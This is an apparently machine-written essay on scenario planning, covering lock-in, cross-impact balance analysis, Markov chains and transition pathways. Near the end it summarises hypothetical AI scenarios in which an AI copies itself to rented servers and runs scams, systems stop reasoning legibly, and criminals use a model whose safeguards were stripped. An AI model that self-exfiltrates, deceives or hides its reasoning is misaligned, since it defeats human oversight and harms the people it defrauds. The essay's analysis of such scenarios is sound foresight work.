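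If the two types of buyer arrive at random with equal probability, one technology will eventually get far enough ahead to win. This takes about 440 buyers on average, and nobody can tell beforehand which technology it will be. Differences in taste keep the mixture going for a while. The equation leaves out these differences, so any lead is enough to win in it.

Arthur also showed that a technology could win even if its rival would have become better. In another version, everybody at first gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B improves three times as much with each adoption. After 30 adoptions each they would be equally good, and after 90 B would be worth 31 and A only 19. But buyers look only at what the technologies are worth now, so they all choose A, and B never gets the adoptions that would improve it.

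The standard historical example is the QWERTY keyboard. According to the economic historian Paul David, typing schools and manuals happened to teach touch typing on QWERTY machines first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because they could find typists trained on them, which gave more people a reason to learn QWERTY. David thought the Dvorak keyboard, which came out in the 1930s, was better but arrived too late to gain more than a small foothold.

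The economists Liebowitz and Margolis have disputed such stories for decades. In *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement* (2013), they recall how the theory came to be used in antitrust cases, most famously the one against Microsoft, and how they challenged both the evidence for it and its relevance to real markets. Puffert recounts how they showed that the experiments favouring the Dvorak keyboard were dubious, and cited studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. They also made a more general objection to Arthur's model. If B will be much better in the end, its supplier can sell it below cost at first and recover the money later, so buyers needn't get stuck with A.

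Puffert replies that suppliers can do this only if they know which technology will turn out better, and they often don't know when the technology is new. He adds that Liebowitz and Margolis never dealt with David's explanation of how QWERTY won. They suggested that typewriter makers could have trained typists on other keyboards, but gave no evidence that the makers did so while QWERTY was taking over. Foresight doesn't always prevent lock-in, either, and Arthur found that buyers' expectations about what others will choose can make it more likely, presumably because people prefer to join the side they expect to win.

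Neither side disputes that one keyboard took nearly the whole market; the criticism mainly weakens the claim that a worse keyboard won. The argument matters to planners mainly when they try to predict which scenario will displace the others. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, planners can learn a lot by asking which system would serve the city better. If Arthur is right, that question may tell them little, and they should pay more attention to small early events, such as which operator gets the first contract at the railway station.

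### Scenarios that leave no room for others

Some scenarios can't coexist because they involve something that affects the whole world. If AI systems wipe out humanity, as in Aaronson and Barak's Paperclipalypse, no country can live in their Futurama scenario. The IPCC's climate scenarios are a less extreme case. One country can burn coal while its neighbour runs on wind, but world emissions in 2100 can't be both as high as in A2 and as low as in B1, and both countries share the same atmosphere.

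Authors who say their scenarios aren't mutually exclusive don't always make this exception. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) says the future "will include elements from each scenario" and could move from one into others, though its foreword says only that the future "may" involve elements from all of them. But the five scenarios follow three different paths of technical progress. By 2030, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks on the slowest path, and outperforms experts at virtually all of them on the fastest.

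These descriptions refer to the most capable systems anywhere and cover all tasks, so only one of them can be true at a given time, even if AI is far better at some tasks than at others. By contrast, Slow Burn and Open Frontier could both be true at once in neighbouring countries, because both assume that progress slows and they differ in such things as how widely people adopt AI and how many jobs it displaces. Take-Off, the scenario with the fastest progress, can't be true alongside either of them, though some of its elements could, such as a race between developers who neglect safety.

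The OECD scenarios need a similar qualification. In Vulnerable World, threats to human existence require nearly perfect cooperation between all countries. Cass-Beggs and colleagues could reasonably call this scenario compatible with Multitrack World if they meant the threats, since a divided world can face them too. But countries can't cooperate almost perfectly while they are split into clusters that distrust one another, as they are in Multitrack World.

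An author can find out whether two scenarios can coexist by asking which quantities distinguish them and whether those quantities can vary from place to place.

| Scenario set | Can differ from place to place | Has one value for everybody |
|---|---|---|
| The invented city | Who owns the vehicles in each district | Whether the council bans private cars citywide |
| Climate scenarios | Each country's emissions | Greenhouse gases in the atmosphere |
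| Government Office for Science | Adoption of AI, loss of jobs | What the most capable AI systems can do |
| World Economic Forum | How ready workers are for AI | How fast the most advanced AI improves |

The World Economic Forum's scenarios Supercharged Progress and Age of Displacement both assume very rapid progress in AI, but differ in whether workers are ready for it. So they could coexist in two countries with different schools and training. Either could coexist with Stalled Progress only if some countries had no access to the best systems.

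A dangerous AI system or a new virus may appear in a single city, and for a few weeks life elsewhere may go on as it would have in a different scenario. But if its effects can cross borders, the two scenarios coexist only until those effects arrive. If the effects are also irreversible, the new scenario is absorbing, which means the world can't leave it once it has entered.

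## Scenarios merging into one

A mixture of scenarios can give way to one prevailing pattern in two ways. One scenario may absorb the others by spreading to the places and groups that used to follow them. If the centre, then the suburbs, and finally the plumbers with their vans switch to shared vehicles, Fleets has absorbed Cars and Transit and describes the whole city. Or elements of several scenarios may combine into a hybrid, like the households that rent their own cars to the fleet operator. None of the planners' stories describes a city where most households do this, although Cars and Fleets each contain part of it.

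Authors sometimes expect one of their scenarios to turn into another. In Unstable Pause, one of a set of AI scenarios by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, a serious incident slows AI development. Competition then pushes developers to build larger systems again, and the outcome may come to resemble Arms Race or Takeoff, two other scenarios in the set.

A council that expects one scenario to absorb the others has to work out which one, which is hard when success leads to more success. If it expects a hybrid instead, it has to look outside the set. Suppose three scenarios differ in ten features, and the future can take each feature from any of the three. There are then 3 to the power of ten, or 59,049, combinations, of which only three are pure scenarios. Most of the others make little sense, such as a ban on private cars combined with a programme to build garages for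 them.

### What holds a hybrid together

A hybrid can last if, given its other parts, nobody has a good reason to change the part they control. When households rent out their cars during the day, they earn money from cars that would otherwise sit idle, and the operator gets vehicles without buying them, so both have a reason to continue. By contrast, in a city of dense flats where every household keeps two cars, parking is scarce and expensive. Some households sell a car, shops open within walking distance of them, and then more households sell one too.

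Some hybrids last only because somebody subsidizes them. A tram line through a sprawling suburb picks up few passengers at each stop, and fares don't cover its costs. The line can run for decades if the council funds it every year, but it may close soon after the funding stops.

With three or four factors, planners can think such things through one by one. With ten they need a procedure.

### Striking out combinations

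Morphological analysis is the simplest procedure. Planners list the factors that matter and the possible values of each, form every combination, and strike out those that contain an incompatible pair. Suppose land in the city is dense or sprawling, vehicles are shared or private, and the council's transport money goes to transit or roads. That gives eight combinations. If the planners decide that transit can't work on sprawling land, because too few people live near each stop, they strike out two. If they also decide that shared vehicles can't serve sprawling land, they strike out one more. The remaining five are the two pure scenarios (dense land with shared vehicles and transit, and sprawling land with private vehicles and roads) and three hybrids.

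The Centre for Future Generations built its AI scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI systems speed up AI research at least threefold. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The researchers ruled out combinations containing pairs or triplets of answers they thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They grouped the remaining combinations into about ten scenarios, which they later revised with outside experts.

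The centre excluded scenarios for different reasons. It left out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research because it thought governments wouldn't give AI such priority without very rapid gains, though it admits that judgements of plausibility vary. It also left out worlds in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows. It didn't consider these unlikely, but it thought worlds with misuse were more relevant to policymakers. A reader who sees only the finished set can't tell that a fairly likely hybrid is missing.

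One of the centre's rules looks like pure logic but contains an assumption. It excludes worlds without an international agreement in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Read literally, both conditions hold if the developer with the long lead is Chinese, so the rule assumes that it isn't.

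Some researchers grade pairs of developments instead of striking them out. *Sociotechnical imaginaries of a secure future*, a study of policing and security, uses a scale from 1 (total inconsistency) to 5 (strong mutual support). The researchers rated each pair separately and then agreed on a score. The scale records degrees of consistency that a yes or no would leave out. But the ratings don't show which development in a pair brings about the other, or what happens to a factor when several others push it in opposite directions.

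### Adding up the pressures

A method that Weimer-Jehle published in 2006 deals with both problems, and his *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009) sets out its mathematics. Experts score how strongly each value of one factor promotes or hinders each value of another, usually from −3 to +3. *Exploring "big picture" scenarios for resilience in social–ecological systems*, which uses the method on a river basin, describes 1 as weak, 2 as moderate and 3 as strong. Experts score the influence of land on vehicles separately from the influence of vehicles on land.

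To test a combination, the analyst adds up the scores that each value receives from the rest of the combination:

θ(l) = Σ C(zᵢ → l)

Here l is any value of the factor under test, zᵢ is the value of another factor i in the combination, C(zᵢ → l) is the experts' score for the effect of zᵢ on l, and the sum runs over all the other factors. The combination is consistent if every factor's present value has a total at least as high as that of any alternative value.

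In the city, suppose that dense land, shared vehicles and transit funding promote one another at +2 and hinder one another's alternatives at −2. Sprawling land, private vehicles and road funding do the same. If land is dense, vehicles are shared and funding goes to transit, each of these values gets a total of +4 from the other two, while its alternative gets −4. This combination is therefore consistent, and so is its opposite.

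Now let the council of a dense city with shared vehicles spend its money on roads.

| Factor | Present value | Its total | Its rival's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Dense | +2 from shared vehicles, −2 from roads: 0 | Sprawling: 0 |
| Vehicles | Shared | +2 from dense land, −2 from roads: 0 | Private: 0 |
| Funding | Roads | −2 from dense land, −2 from shared vehicles: −4 | Transit: +4 |

Land and vehicles pass because, for each of them, the other two factors favour different scenarios. Funding fails because the other two factors both favour transit. If the council gives way, the city becomes dense, shared and transit-funded. All six mixtures behave this way. Each has two values from one pure scenario and one from the other, and the two outweigh the one, so the city ends up in the pure scenario it already mostly resembled. Only the two pure scenarios, out of the eight combinations, are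 therefore consistent.

However, the planners may have been wrong about shared vehicles. A fleet operator needs road space, and its customers stop buying bus tickets. Suppose shared vehicles promote road funding at +3 and hinder transit funding at −3, and the other scores stay the same. In the dense city with shared vehicles, roads now get −2 + 3 = +1 and transit gets +2 − 3 = −1. The combination with road funding is now consistent, because the options for land and for vehicles still tie. The combination with transit funding is no longer consistent, since the council would do better to move its money to roads.

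There are still two consistent combinations, but one is now a hybrid. It looks more like Fleets than like either pure scenario, and planners who had started with only those two scenarios would have missed it. The hybrid is only just consistent, because its margins for land and vehicles are both zero. Weimer-Jehle calls a combination "marginal" when its narrowest margin is zero. By contrast, in the sprawling city with private vehicles and road funding, every value beats its rival by 8 points.

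Real studies are much larger. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes a model of ten global systems, each with three to five possible states. That allows between 59,049 and almost ten million combinations, so the institute uses software to test them all.

### Updating step by step

The same scores can show how an inconsistent combination would change. The analyst changes the factors that fail the test to their best-supported values, recalculates the totals, and repeats. Under the usual rule, all the failing factors change at once. Other rules change only the factor under the greatest pressure, or take the factors in order from fastest to slowest. Weimer-Jehle points out that the choice of rule never affects which combinations are consistent, but can affect where the others end up.

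The city with the changed scores is an example. It starts with sprawling land, shared vehicles and transit funding. Dense land scores +4 against −4 for sprawling land, and road funding scores +5 against −5 for transit funding. If both factors change at once, the city becomes dense, keeps its shared vehicles and funds roads, which is the hybrid. If only funding changes, because the pressure on it is greater, the city is still sprawling and still has shared vehicles. The two land options then tie, so land stays sprawling, while vehicles switch to private, and the city ends up in the pure sprawling scenario. The second result seems more realistic, since a council can redirect its budget within a year or two but takes decades to rebuild its suburbs.

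The number of combinations is limited, so updating must either reach a consistent one or repeat itself. In a hypothetical example without land, road funding promotes private cars, which cause jams that turn the council towards transit. Good transit then persuades people to give up their own cars and share, and the emptier streets make road spending popular again. The city goes through all four combinations, none of them consistent, and returns to where it began.

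This can't happen under one-at-a-time updating if the two values in every pair affect each other equally, as in the original city. Weimer-Jehle proves that every step then raises the sum of the totals for the values in the combination, so the system can never return to an earlier combination. In the original city, this sum is −4 for every mixture and +12 for each of the two pure scenarios.

Some cycles come from the updating rule itself. In *Pathways for socio-economic system transitions expressed as a Markov chain*, Schweizer, Jamieson-Lane and colleagues (2023) studied population, income and education in a large world region, using scores supplied by experts. Each variable could be low, medium or high, which gives 27 combinations. They counted how many of these combinations led to each result under two updating rules.

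| Where updating ended | All failing factors at once | One factor at a time, in a fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| Low population, high income, high education | 15 | 17 |
| High population, medium income, medium education | 3 | 4 |
| High population, low income, low education | 1 | 6 |
| Endless alternation between two combinations | 8 | 0 |

The scores were the same in both columns, but under one rule the poor region with little education could be reached only by starting there, while under the other, five more starting points led to it. Schweizer and colleagues say that analysts use updating to find consistent combinations and don't expect it to represent how a real system behaves. Updating also makes sense only for factors that can change back. A technical breakthrough, for example, shouldn't appear in one step and disappear in the next.

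### Health in Latin American cities

Stankov, Useche and colleagues (2021), in *From causal loop diagrams to future scenarios*, applied the method to food, transport and health. They used eleven factors, including car use, street safety, free time, subsidies for public transport and the price of healthy food, each of which could be low or high, making 2,048 combinations. Sixteen experts from six countries judged how the factors affect one another, and the researchers built one matrix for each of three regions. Across the three matrices they found 21 consistent combinations, 19 of them distinct.

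The researchers sorted these futures by three outcomes: chronic disease, physical activity and the consumption of highly processed food. All three were good in six of the 21 futures and bad in ten, and the other five futures were mixed. Five of the six healthy futures still had high prices for healthy food. In the invented city, most mixtures collapse because the scores divide all the values neatly into two opposing groups. The experts' beliefs about Latin American cities didn't divide as neatly, so some mixtures were possible.

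Stankov and colleagues also fixed one factor at a time, as a government might with a subsidy or a law, and looked for combinations that were consistent with it. Low car use, high public transport subsidies and plenty of free time went with the largest share of factors in a healthy state. Planners can use this method to find hybrids like the suburban tram line, which last only while somebody supports one part from outside.

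### How much depends on the scores

The most obvious objection is that the scores are opinions. In the Latin American study, only one expert in each region judged any given pair of factors. Respondents in Guatemala identified 60 of 110 possible influences, and those in Brazil identified 39. The regions may differ by that much, or the respondents may just have answered differently. The panels were too small to tell, which is why the researchers pooled the results.

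A one-point difference of opinion on the seven-point scale can also turn a lasting hybrid into a case of absorption. In the city with the changed scores, suppose one expert thinks that road funding promotes sprawling land at +3 and hinders dense land at −3, rather than at +2 and −2. In the hybrid, dense land then loses by −1 to +1 instead of tying, so the land sprawls and private vehicles follow. All eight starting points now lead to the sprawling city with private vehicles and road funding.

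Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, replies that people who write scenarios by intuition also use opinions, and have to combine them in their heads. Ten factors have 90 possible influences on one another, of which about half usually matter. A scenario writer would have to keep about 45 in mind, but psychologists have found that people can reliably handle about seven items at once, or fewer. He compares CIB with formal rules for predicting how patients or offenders will behave, which have tended to do better than experts discussing the case.

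The comparison supports part of his claim. A computer will correctly add up 45 influences for 59,049 combinations, which nobody can do at a workshop. But psychologists could check the formal rules against what patients and offenders later did, while hardly anyone can check a matrix about 2050 that way. Correct addition also doesn't improve bad scores. Weimer-Jehle's own list of the method's limits includes residual subjectivity and the fact that it studies people's mental models of reality instead of reality. Some users may not mind the second limit, since Wack wanted scenarios to expose those mental models.

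Another reply is that the experts have a manageable task. According to *Using cause-effect graphs to elicit expert knowledge for cross-impact balance analysis*, older cross-impact methods asked for conditional and joint probabilities, so an expert had to foresee what the whole network of influences would produce. Here an expert on housing only has to say how strongly road building encourages sprawl, and the computer works out the combined effect of all the influences. Experts may still disagree about how strong each influence is.

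Analysts can also measure how much the disagreement matters. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026), a preprint on Germany's energy transition, attaches a level of confidence to each score, varies the scores at random, and counts how often a combination stays consistent. Suppose the planners add small random errors, as likely to be positive as negative, to every score in the city where shared vehicles favour roads. The errors tip the tie for land against the hybrid in half the runs, and do the same to the tie for vehicles, so the hybrid stays consistent in only about a quarter of them. The sprawling scenario, with its margins of 8, stays consistent in nearly all. A council could reasonably treat the sprawling scenario as a robust conclusion from the planners' beliefs, and the hybrid as something to investigate further.

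On expert panels, a dominant person can decide the consensus and nobody records the dissent. Ross and Ross address this more radically by having one large language model play five experts who argue over every score. They kept transcripts of more than 250,000 words, so anyone can inspect the reasoning, which is rarely possible with a workshop. But the five experts come from a single model and may share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that a score is right.

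### Consistent and likely

A consistent combination isn't necessarily probable. Users of the method easily confuse the two, and Stankov and colleagues sometimes call their consistent combinations "most likely". Like any claim of internal consistency, the scores include judgements about likelihood, but only about how likely one development is to lead to another, such as new roads leading to private cars. The matrix doesn't show how likely the council is to build the roads, or how likely an outside shock is to change several factors together.

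An inconsistent combination can still occur. The other factors are pushing it to change, but the matrix doesn't show how fast. A city could spend thirty years in one, which is as long as many planners need to look ahead. As Ross and Ross acknowledge, scores of this kind also can't guarantee that the parts make a believable story, so somebody still has to write the story and check whether it is believable.

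Schweizer and colleagues accept the number of starting points leading to a combination as a rough indication of its importance, but in their own results this number depends heavily on the updating rule. Counting also gives every starting point the same weight, although a real city has only one. In the example where shared vehicles favour roads, four of the eight starting points lead to the dense hybrid when all the failing factors change at once, but that doesn't give the hybrid a 50 per cent chance. A city that is already sprawling, with private cars and a budget full of road schemes, will stay that way until something outside the matrix changes it.

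## Scenarios following one another

Over a long enough period, something outside a scenario usually changes it. In 1880 people in American cities got around on foot or behind horses. Companies then built electric trams, and by the 1950s most residents travelled by car. If a planner in 1880 had written scenarios called Horses, Trams and Cars, it would have been a mistake to ask which one would win, because each roughly described a different period.

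This is succession, in which one scenario prevails for a period and then gives way to another. Scenarios look like rivals partly because their authors describe them all at the same date. Private cars and shared vehicles can't both carry nearly all the invented city's trips in 2045, but Cars could hold in 2045, Fleets in 2065 and Transit in 2085. (Some observers have read the scenarios that a group of Colombians wrote for their country in the 1990s in this way, as successive periods.)

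The council needs to know the order and dates of the scenarios because what it builds has to pay for itself. A car park that takes 25 years to earn back its cost is a good investment if the city stays in the Cars scenario until 2055, even if trams run across the site afterwards.

### Moves from decade to decade

Suppose the city is in Cars in 2025. Once a decade it either stays in its present scenario or moves to another, with these invented chances:

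| Present scenario | Cars next | Fleets next | Transit next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Fleets | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Transit | 0% | 0% | 100% |

This is a Markov chain, a process in which the chances of the next move depend only on the present state. To get the chances of each scenario in 2045, the planners add up the probabilities of the routes that lead to it. The city can be in Cars then because it never left (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or because it moved to Fleets and came back (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02), so the total chance is 51 per cent. The planners can repeat the calculation for later decades.

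| Year | Cars | Fleets | Transit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 2045 | 51% | 30% | 19% |
| 2055 | 39% | 34% | 27% |
| 2065 | 31% | 35% | 34% |
| 2075 | 25% | 34% | 41% |
| 2125 | 12% | 23% | 65% |

Cars is the most probable scenario until 2055, Fleets leads narrowly in 2065, and Transit leads from 2075 on. Three planners could therefore each name a different scenario as the most likely and all be right, if they were thinking of different years.

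The city has a 0.3 chance of leaving Cars each decade, so it stays there for an average of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, decades. Its chance of leaving Fleets is 0.2, so it stays there for an average of 5 decades. When it leaves Cars, it goes to Fleets twice as often as to Transit, so two thirds of all possible histories pass through Fleets before they reach Transit. A depot for shared vehicles could therefore be worth building even though the city never settles in Fleets for good.

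### Never leaving

Transit is an absorbing scenario here, because the city never leaves it once it has entered. The chance that the city has avoided Transit is 90 per cent after one decade and 0.9 to the power of ten, or 35 per cent, after ten. The chance that it is in Transit therefore rises from 10 to 65 per cent, even though Transit hasn't become more attractive, because each decade gives the city another opportunity to enter it.

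This also applies to scenarios people would rather avoid. If the chance of entering an absorbing scenario is 2 per cent per decade, it is 18 per cent over a century and 64 per cent over five centuries. Somebody planning ten years ahead might reasonably ignore such a scenario, but somebody choosing a site for nuclear waste shouldn't.

It is a strong assumption that the city never goes back from Transit to Cars, since many American cities tore up their trams. Suppose instead that it has a 5 per cent chance of going back each decade. The chance of being in Transit in 2125 is then 54 per cent instead of 65, and in the long run it levels off at two thirds instead of approaching certainty. But in 2045 it is 18.5 per cent instead of 19. The planners would therefore learn almost nothing about which assumption is right from watching the city for twenty years, although their long-run expectations depend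 on it.

### History and choice

The chain has no memory, so a city that has been in Cars for ten years has the same 30 per cent chance of leaving as one that has been there for eighty. After eighty years of building around cars, a real city has more suburbs that rail can't serve, which makes leaving Cars harder, and perhaps worse traffic jams, which make people keener to change. Planners can account for some of this history by splitting Cars into an early and a late version with different chances of leaving. But each split adds more probabilities that planners have to guess, because a single city changes scenario too few times in a century to estimate them from its record.

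The chain also leaves out people's decisions. In a real city, the 10 per cent chance of moving to Transit is largely the chance that the council votes to build the lines. Rail won't arrive if councillors take the 65 per cent to mean that it will come whatever they do, and so don't vote for it.

The percentages therefore matter much less than two conclusions that hold even if the percentages change moderately: the most likely scenario can depend on the year, and an absorbing scenario (one that cannot be left once it begins) becomes more likely over time.

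### Which moves are possible

Planners have to decide whether one scenario could lead to another before they can estimate the chance that it will. Russell Rhyne described a method for this, field anomaly relaxation, in a 1974 paper. It starts like morphological analysis, but planners then place the surviving combinations on a tree whose branches show which could lead to which, instead of presenting them as rival end states.

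Duczynski (2000), in *A Practitioner's Experience of Using Field Anomaly Relaxation (FAR) to Craft Futures*, describes how a group used the method to plan for Australian special operations forces. The group collected more than 60 outside influences and condensed them into seven, such as regional stability, the state of the economy and the condition of the environment. Each could take three to five values, which gave 14,400 combinations. The group removed those that contained incompatible pairs of values, leaving 403, and then bundled similar combinations into 46 clusters.

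The group wrote the clusters on sticky notes and moved them around a wall until no disagreements were left. One branch led from a fairly stable world to one with a ruined environment and a weaker economy. The group could attribute this change to continuing damage from forest fires in Malaysia and Indonesia.

Bundling makes the tree manageable, but it can hide differences that affect which scenario comes next. Duczynski put combinations in the same cluster if they differed by one step on no more than three of the seven factors, reasoning that the underlying theme stayed the same. By that rule, two cities that both rely on cars may look alike, even though only one has bought the land for a tram line and so could be in Transit ten years later.

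In an extract in FoAM's *Field Anomaly Relaxation*, the analyst Geoffrey Coyle compares the surviving combinations to stepping stones. He thinks the steps between them turn pictures of end states into stories, and he tests each step by asking, "Can I see this world leading to that one?" This is a reasonable way to rule out impossible steps, but a poor guide to how likely the others are, because people tend to think an event more probable when they can picture its cause.

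Coyle also has a check that anyone writing a set of scenarios could use. One of the combinations of factors has to describe the present, and if none does, something is wrong with the list of factors. People who write only about 2045 can easily skip this check and produce end states that nobody can connect to today.

He estimates that a full study takes about 20 person-weeks. For people in a hurry, he suggests a version that takes about two days, in which the team starts with the present and two or three believable end points, adds a few states in between, and connects them. But a team that chooses its end points first will look for steps that lead there, and may not notice that the present could more easily lead somewhere else.

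Duczynski's group put no dates on its tree, and a tree of this kind has no probabilities. A council with such a tree would know that Fleets can lead to Transit, but not whether to expect this before the car park has paid for itself. The updating steps in cross-impact analysis have no dates either.

### Three patterns from the start

On a tree, the city is in one place at a time. Three Horizons, a framework for group discussion, deals with patterns that coexist as well as follow one another. Its users look for three patterns that are all present from the start and ask how common each will be as time passes. The first horizon is the prevailing way of doing things, which loses ground as conditions change. The third is the pattern that may replace it, which already exists in small pockets. The second is the unsettled zone between them, where people try things out. *Three Horizons*, an article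 by Sharpe, the framework's main developer, describes the three as "qualities of the future in the present".

In the invented city, private cars would be the first horizon. The third might be a city built around rail, already visible in a few streets near the station. Shared vehicles would then belong to the second.

*Three Horizons*, a wiki entry on the method, describes how users separate innovations that end up prolonging the old system from those that help replace it. Shared vehicles could do either. Rail gains passengers if they take residents to the tram stop, but the car-based street plan may last another thirty years if they take residents door to door along wide roads. A traffic count in 2040 might show the same number of shared vehicles in both cases, so planners would have to find out where the trips end.

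The same entry quotes Fazey and Leicester (2022), who point out that today's first horizon was once a third. Cars, for example, were a vision before they became business as usual. By the same reasoning, planners in a city that reaches Transit will eventually look for pockets of whatever comes next.

Sharpe, Hodgson and colleagues (2016) report in *Three horizons* that they have used the framework in about 180 situations. A British government project applied it to transport infrastructure, where investments can last 50 to 100 years, and a large European oil company combined it with scenarios to plan its research on renewable energy. Sharpe and colleagues say they aren't testing whether the framework works. Their paper is good evidence that experienced facilitators find the three patterns useful for getting people to talk, but not that change follows those patterns.

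Fazey and Leicester say that one horizon is better than another only in being more viable as conditions change. In practice, groups often use the third horizon for a future they want. This biased choice assumes that the succession ends well, and the group may overlook a third pattern that nobody likes.

### What sets off a change

A scenario can end through exhaustion, when its success uses up what it depends on. For example, each extra car takes up road space, until driving is slower than walking. A scenario can also end because of an outside shock, such as a war or a jump in the oil price, or because people set out to replace it. If the city leaves Cars through exhaustion, the chance of leaving grows the longer it stays. If it leaves because of shocks, the chance may be about the same in every decade, as in the chain. If people decide to replace Cars, the chance may jump after an election.

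*Typology of sociotechnical transition pathways* (Geels and Schot, 2007) gives the most detailed account of how such causes combine. It calls a prevailing system a regime, meaning a technology together with the rules, habits, skills and investments that keep it in place. New technologies start in niches, where enthusiasts or subsidies protect them while they still perform badly. The landscape surrounds both and consists of conditions that nobody in the regime can influence in the short run. A regime tends to give way when the landscape puts pressure on it and a niche technology is ready.

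The change takes a different course if the pressure comes when no alternative is ready, or if the new technology fits into the old system. Geels and Schot distinguish four pathways.

| Pathway | What happens | In the invented city |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Pressure is moderate and no replacement is ready, so existing firms adapt | Carmakers sell smaller electric cars, and the council charges for road use |
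| Reconfiguration | Existing firms adopt new parts to solve local problems, and these gradually change the whole system | Bus companies replace night buses with shared vehicles, then daytime routes |
| Technological substitution | Pressure comes when a replacement is ready | Fuel doubles in price when fleets already run cheaply in the centre |
| De-alignment and re-alignment | A large, sudden change breaks the old system before there is a clear replacement | Insurers abandon private drivers, and several kinds of transport compete for years |

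The pathways can follow one another. When outside pressure builds slowly but becomes very strong, Geels and Schot expect existing firms to adapt first and then, as their problems get worse, to adopt new parts. If that isn't enough, newcomers may replace the firms or the system may break up. So a planner who sees carmakers adapting successfully in 2035 can't conclude that Cars is safe, because a much larger change would begin the same way.

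In *The enactment of socio-technical transition pathways*, Geels, Kern and colleagues (2016) looked for such shifts in the German and British electricity industries between 1990 and 2014. In Germany, new entrants with small renewable plants were displacing the utilities, until the utilities fought back and the rules changed. In Britain, the established companies built large renewable plants themselves, and built more as government policy became stronger. Both countries were moving towards low-carbon electricity, but struggles over the rules changed the routes they took. The chain cannot represent this, because its probabilities stay the same whoever wins those struggles.

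Geels and Schot are sceptical about deliberate action. They say that no transition is planned and coordinated "from the outset", though every transition becomes coordinated at some point, as different groups align their plans. Sharpe and colleagues describe how semiconductor companies shared a roadmap based on the expectation that computing power would grow exponentially, and how their joint effort helped to make this happen. This isn't a counterexample, because the companies were continuing an existing trend rather than replacing one system with another. Such a replacement usually means that somebody powerful has to lose.

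Whether one scenario has replaced another can depend on the observer. In an example from a criticism that Geels and Schot discuss, a switch from coal to gas replaces the regime for someone who studies fuels, but may be just a change of input for someone who studies the whole electricity system. Likewise, if every driver in the city switches from petrol to electric cars, the scenario has changed for the owner of a petrol station, but the road planners are still in Cars. Planners who say that one scenario will follow another should therefore say which measurement would show the change.

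### A bias towards continuity

In 2020 Paul Raskin and Rob Swart criticized scenario studies for mostly describing futures that grow gradually out of the present, while neglecting discontinuities, both sudden breakdowns and deliberate transformations.

This criticism applies to some sets of scenarios much more than others. In the British road traffic projections, traffic grows in all seven scenarios. Scenarios built on a quantitative model are especially open to the criticism, because the model's equations usually describe how the present system behaves, and someone has to add any break by hand. Wack's 1972 scenarios, by contrast, included a sudden disruption of the oil supply, and he presented the smooth alternatives as miracles.

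The chain shows how much a set of smooth scenarios could miss. A city in Cars has a 70 per cent chance of staying there in any decade, but only a 17 per cent chance (0.7 to the power of five) of staying there without a break until 2075.

A set of scenarios should include at least one break, even if its authors don't know which one to include. Many shocks are possible, each of them is unlikely, and a set has room for only a few stories, so authors need to choose carefully.

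### Five AI scenarios with ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five core scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff), each of which branches into two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and in whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop the most advanced systems. In *Advanced AI*, the version published as a paper, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) say they haven't defined these two dimensions precisely and that each scenario's position is approximate. They don't claim to predict a single outcome.

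Plateau, Big AI and Diplomacy all start in mid-2025, but from different assumptions. The set is therefore more like several small trees than one tree like Rhyne's. It shows where Plateau splits into its two endings, but not where a world heading for Plateau could still have turned into Big AI.

| Core scenario | Endings | When they part | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem | Mid-2027 | Whether one very large training run succeeds |
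| Big AI | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail | Early 2027 | How far an American ban on open models reaches, and whether Europe has a competitive model |
| Diplomacy | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause | Early 2029 | Mainly whether research on controlling AI succeeds |

At the start of Plateau, developers run short of good training data and investors lose interest. The leading company then bets on a training run with five times as much computing power as any public model has used. In A Bright Winter, the gains are modest, share prices fall, and people keep using the tools they have. In Decentralised Mayhem, the run succeeds. A rival releases a comparable model that anyone can download, a research group removes its safeguards, and criminals use it for a wave of cyberattacks.

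This second ending takes several more steps after the training run, and it starts by contradicting one of Plateau's assumptions, that more computing power no longer helps much. It could as easily be a separate scenario in which Plateau lasted two years and then ended.

Big AI splits into two endings over a political decision. In both, the American government restricts open models above a certain size. In The Agent Economy, Europe responds by requiring publicly funded models to be open, and a European company trains one that can compete. Four of the five big American companies stay in Europe. In Silicon Blackmail, the restriction also reaches computing providers abroad, Europe has no good alternative, and the American companies can threaten to leave. Because the law and Europe's technical success both differ between the endings, readers can't tell which matters more. A third ending, with the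 harsher law and a successful European company, would have helped separate their effects.

In Diplomacy, an AI system copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly through scams. Governments then agree to cooperate, and in 2029 the United States and China stop their companies from releasing more capable models, though both go on developing them internally. In one ending, Licensed Utopia, researchers find a way to detect whether a system is being deceptive, and an international licensing treaty follows. In the other, Unstable Pause, new systems no longer reason in text that people can read, and the ban on releases keeps outside researchers from studying the systems they are trying to make safe. The same agreement can lead to either ending, so getting governments to act is only part of the problem.

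The scenarios end at different dates, which matters when comparing their endings. A Bright Winter stops in early 2029, when the Diplomacy story has only just reached its split, and Licensed Utopia stops in late 2032. Nothing in A Bright Winter rules out a later move to one of the faster scenarios, and its investors are already becoming more optimistic by 2028. The centre itself acknowledges that Unstable Pause may come to resemble Arms Race or Takeoff.

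The world can leave these endings, although some events in them are irreversible. In Decentralised Mayhem, nobody can take the released model back off the internet, but governments tighten their laws, companies buy better defences, and people learn to live with the attacks. The world can then move on to another scenario, though it can't return to where it was before the release.

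## Scenario sets compared with what happened

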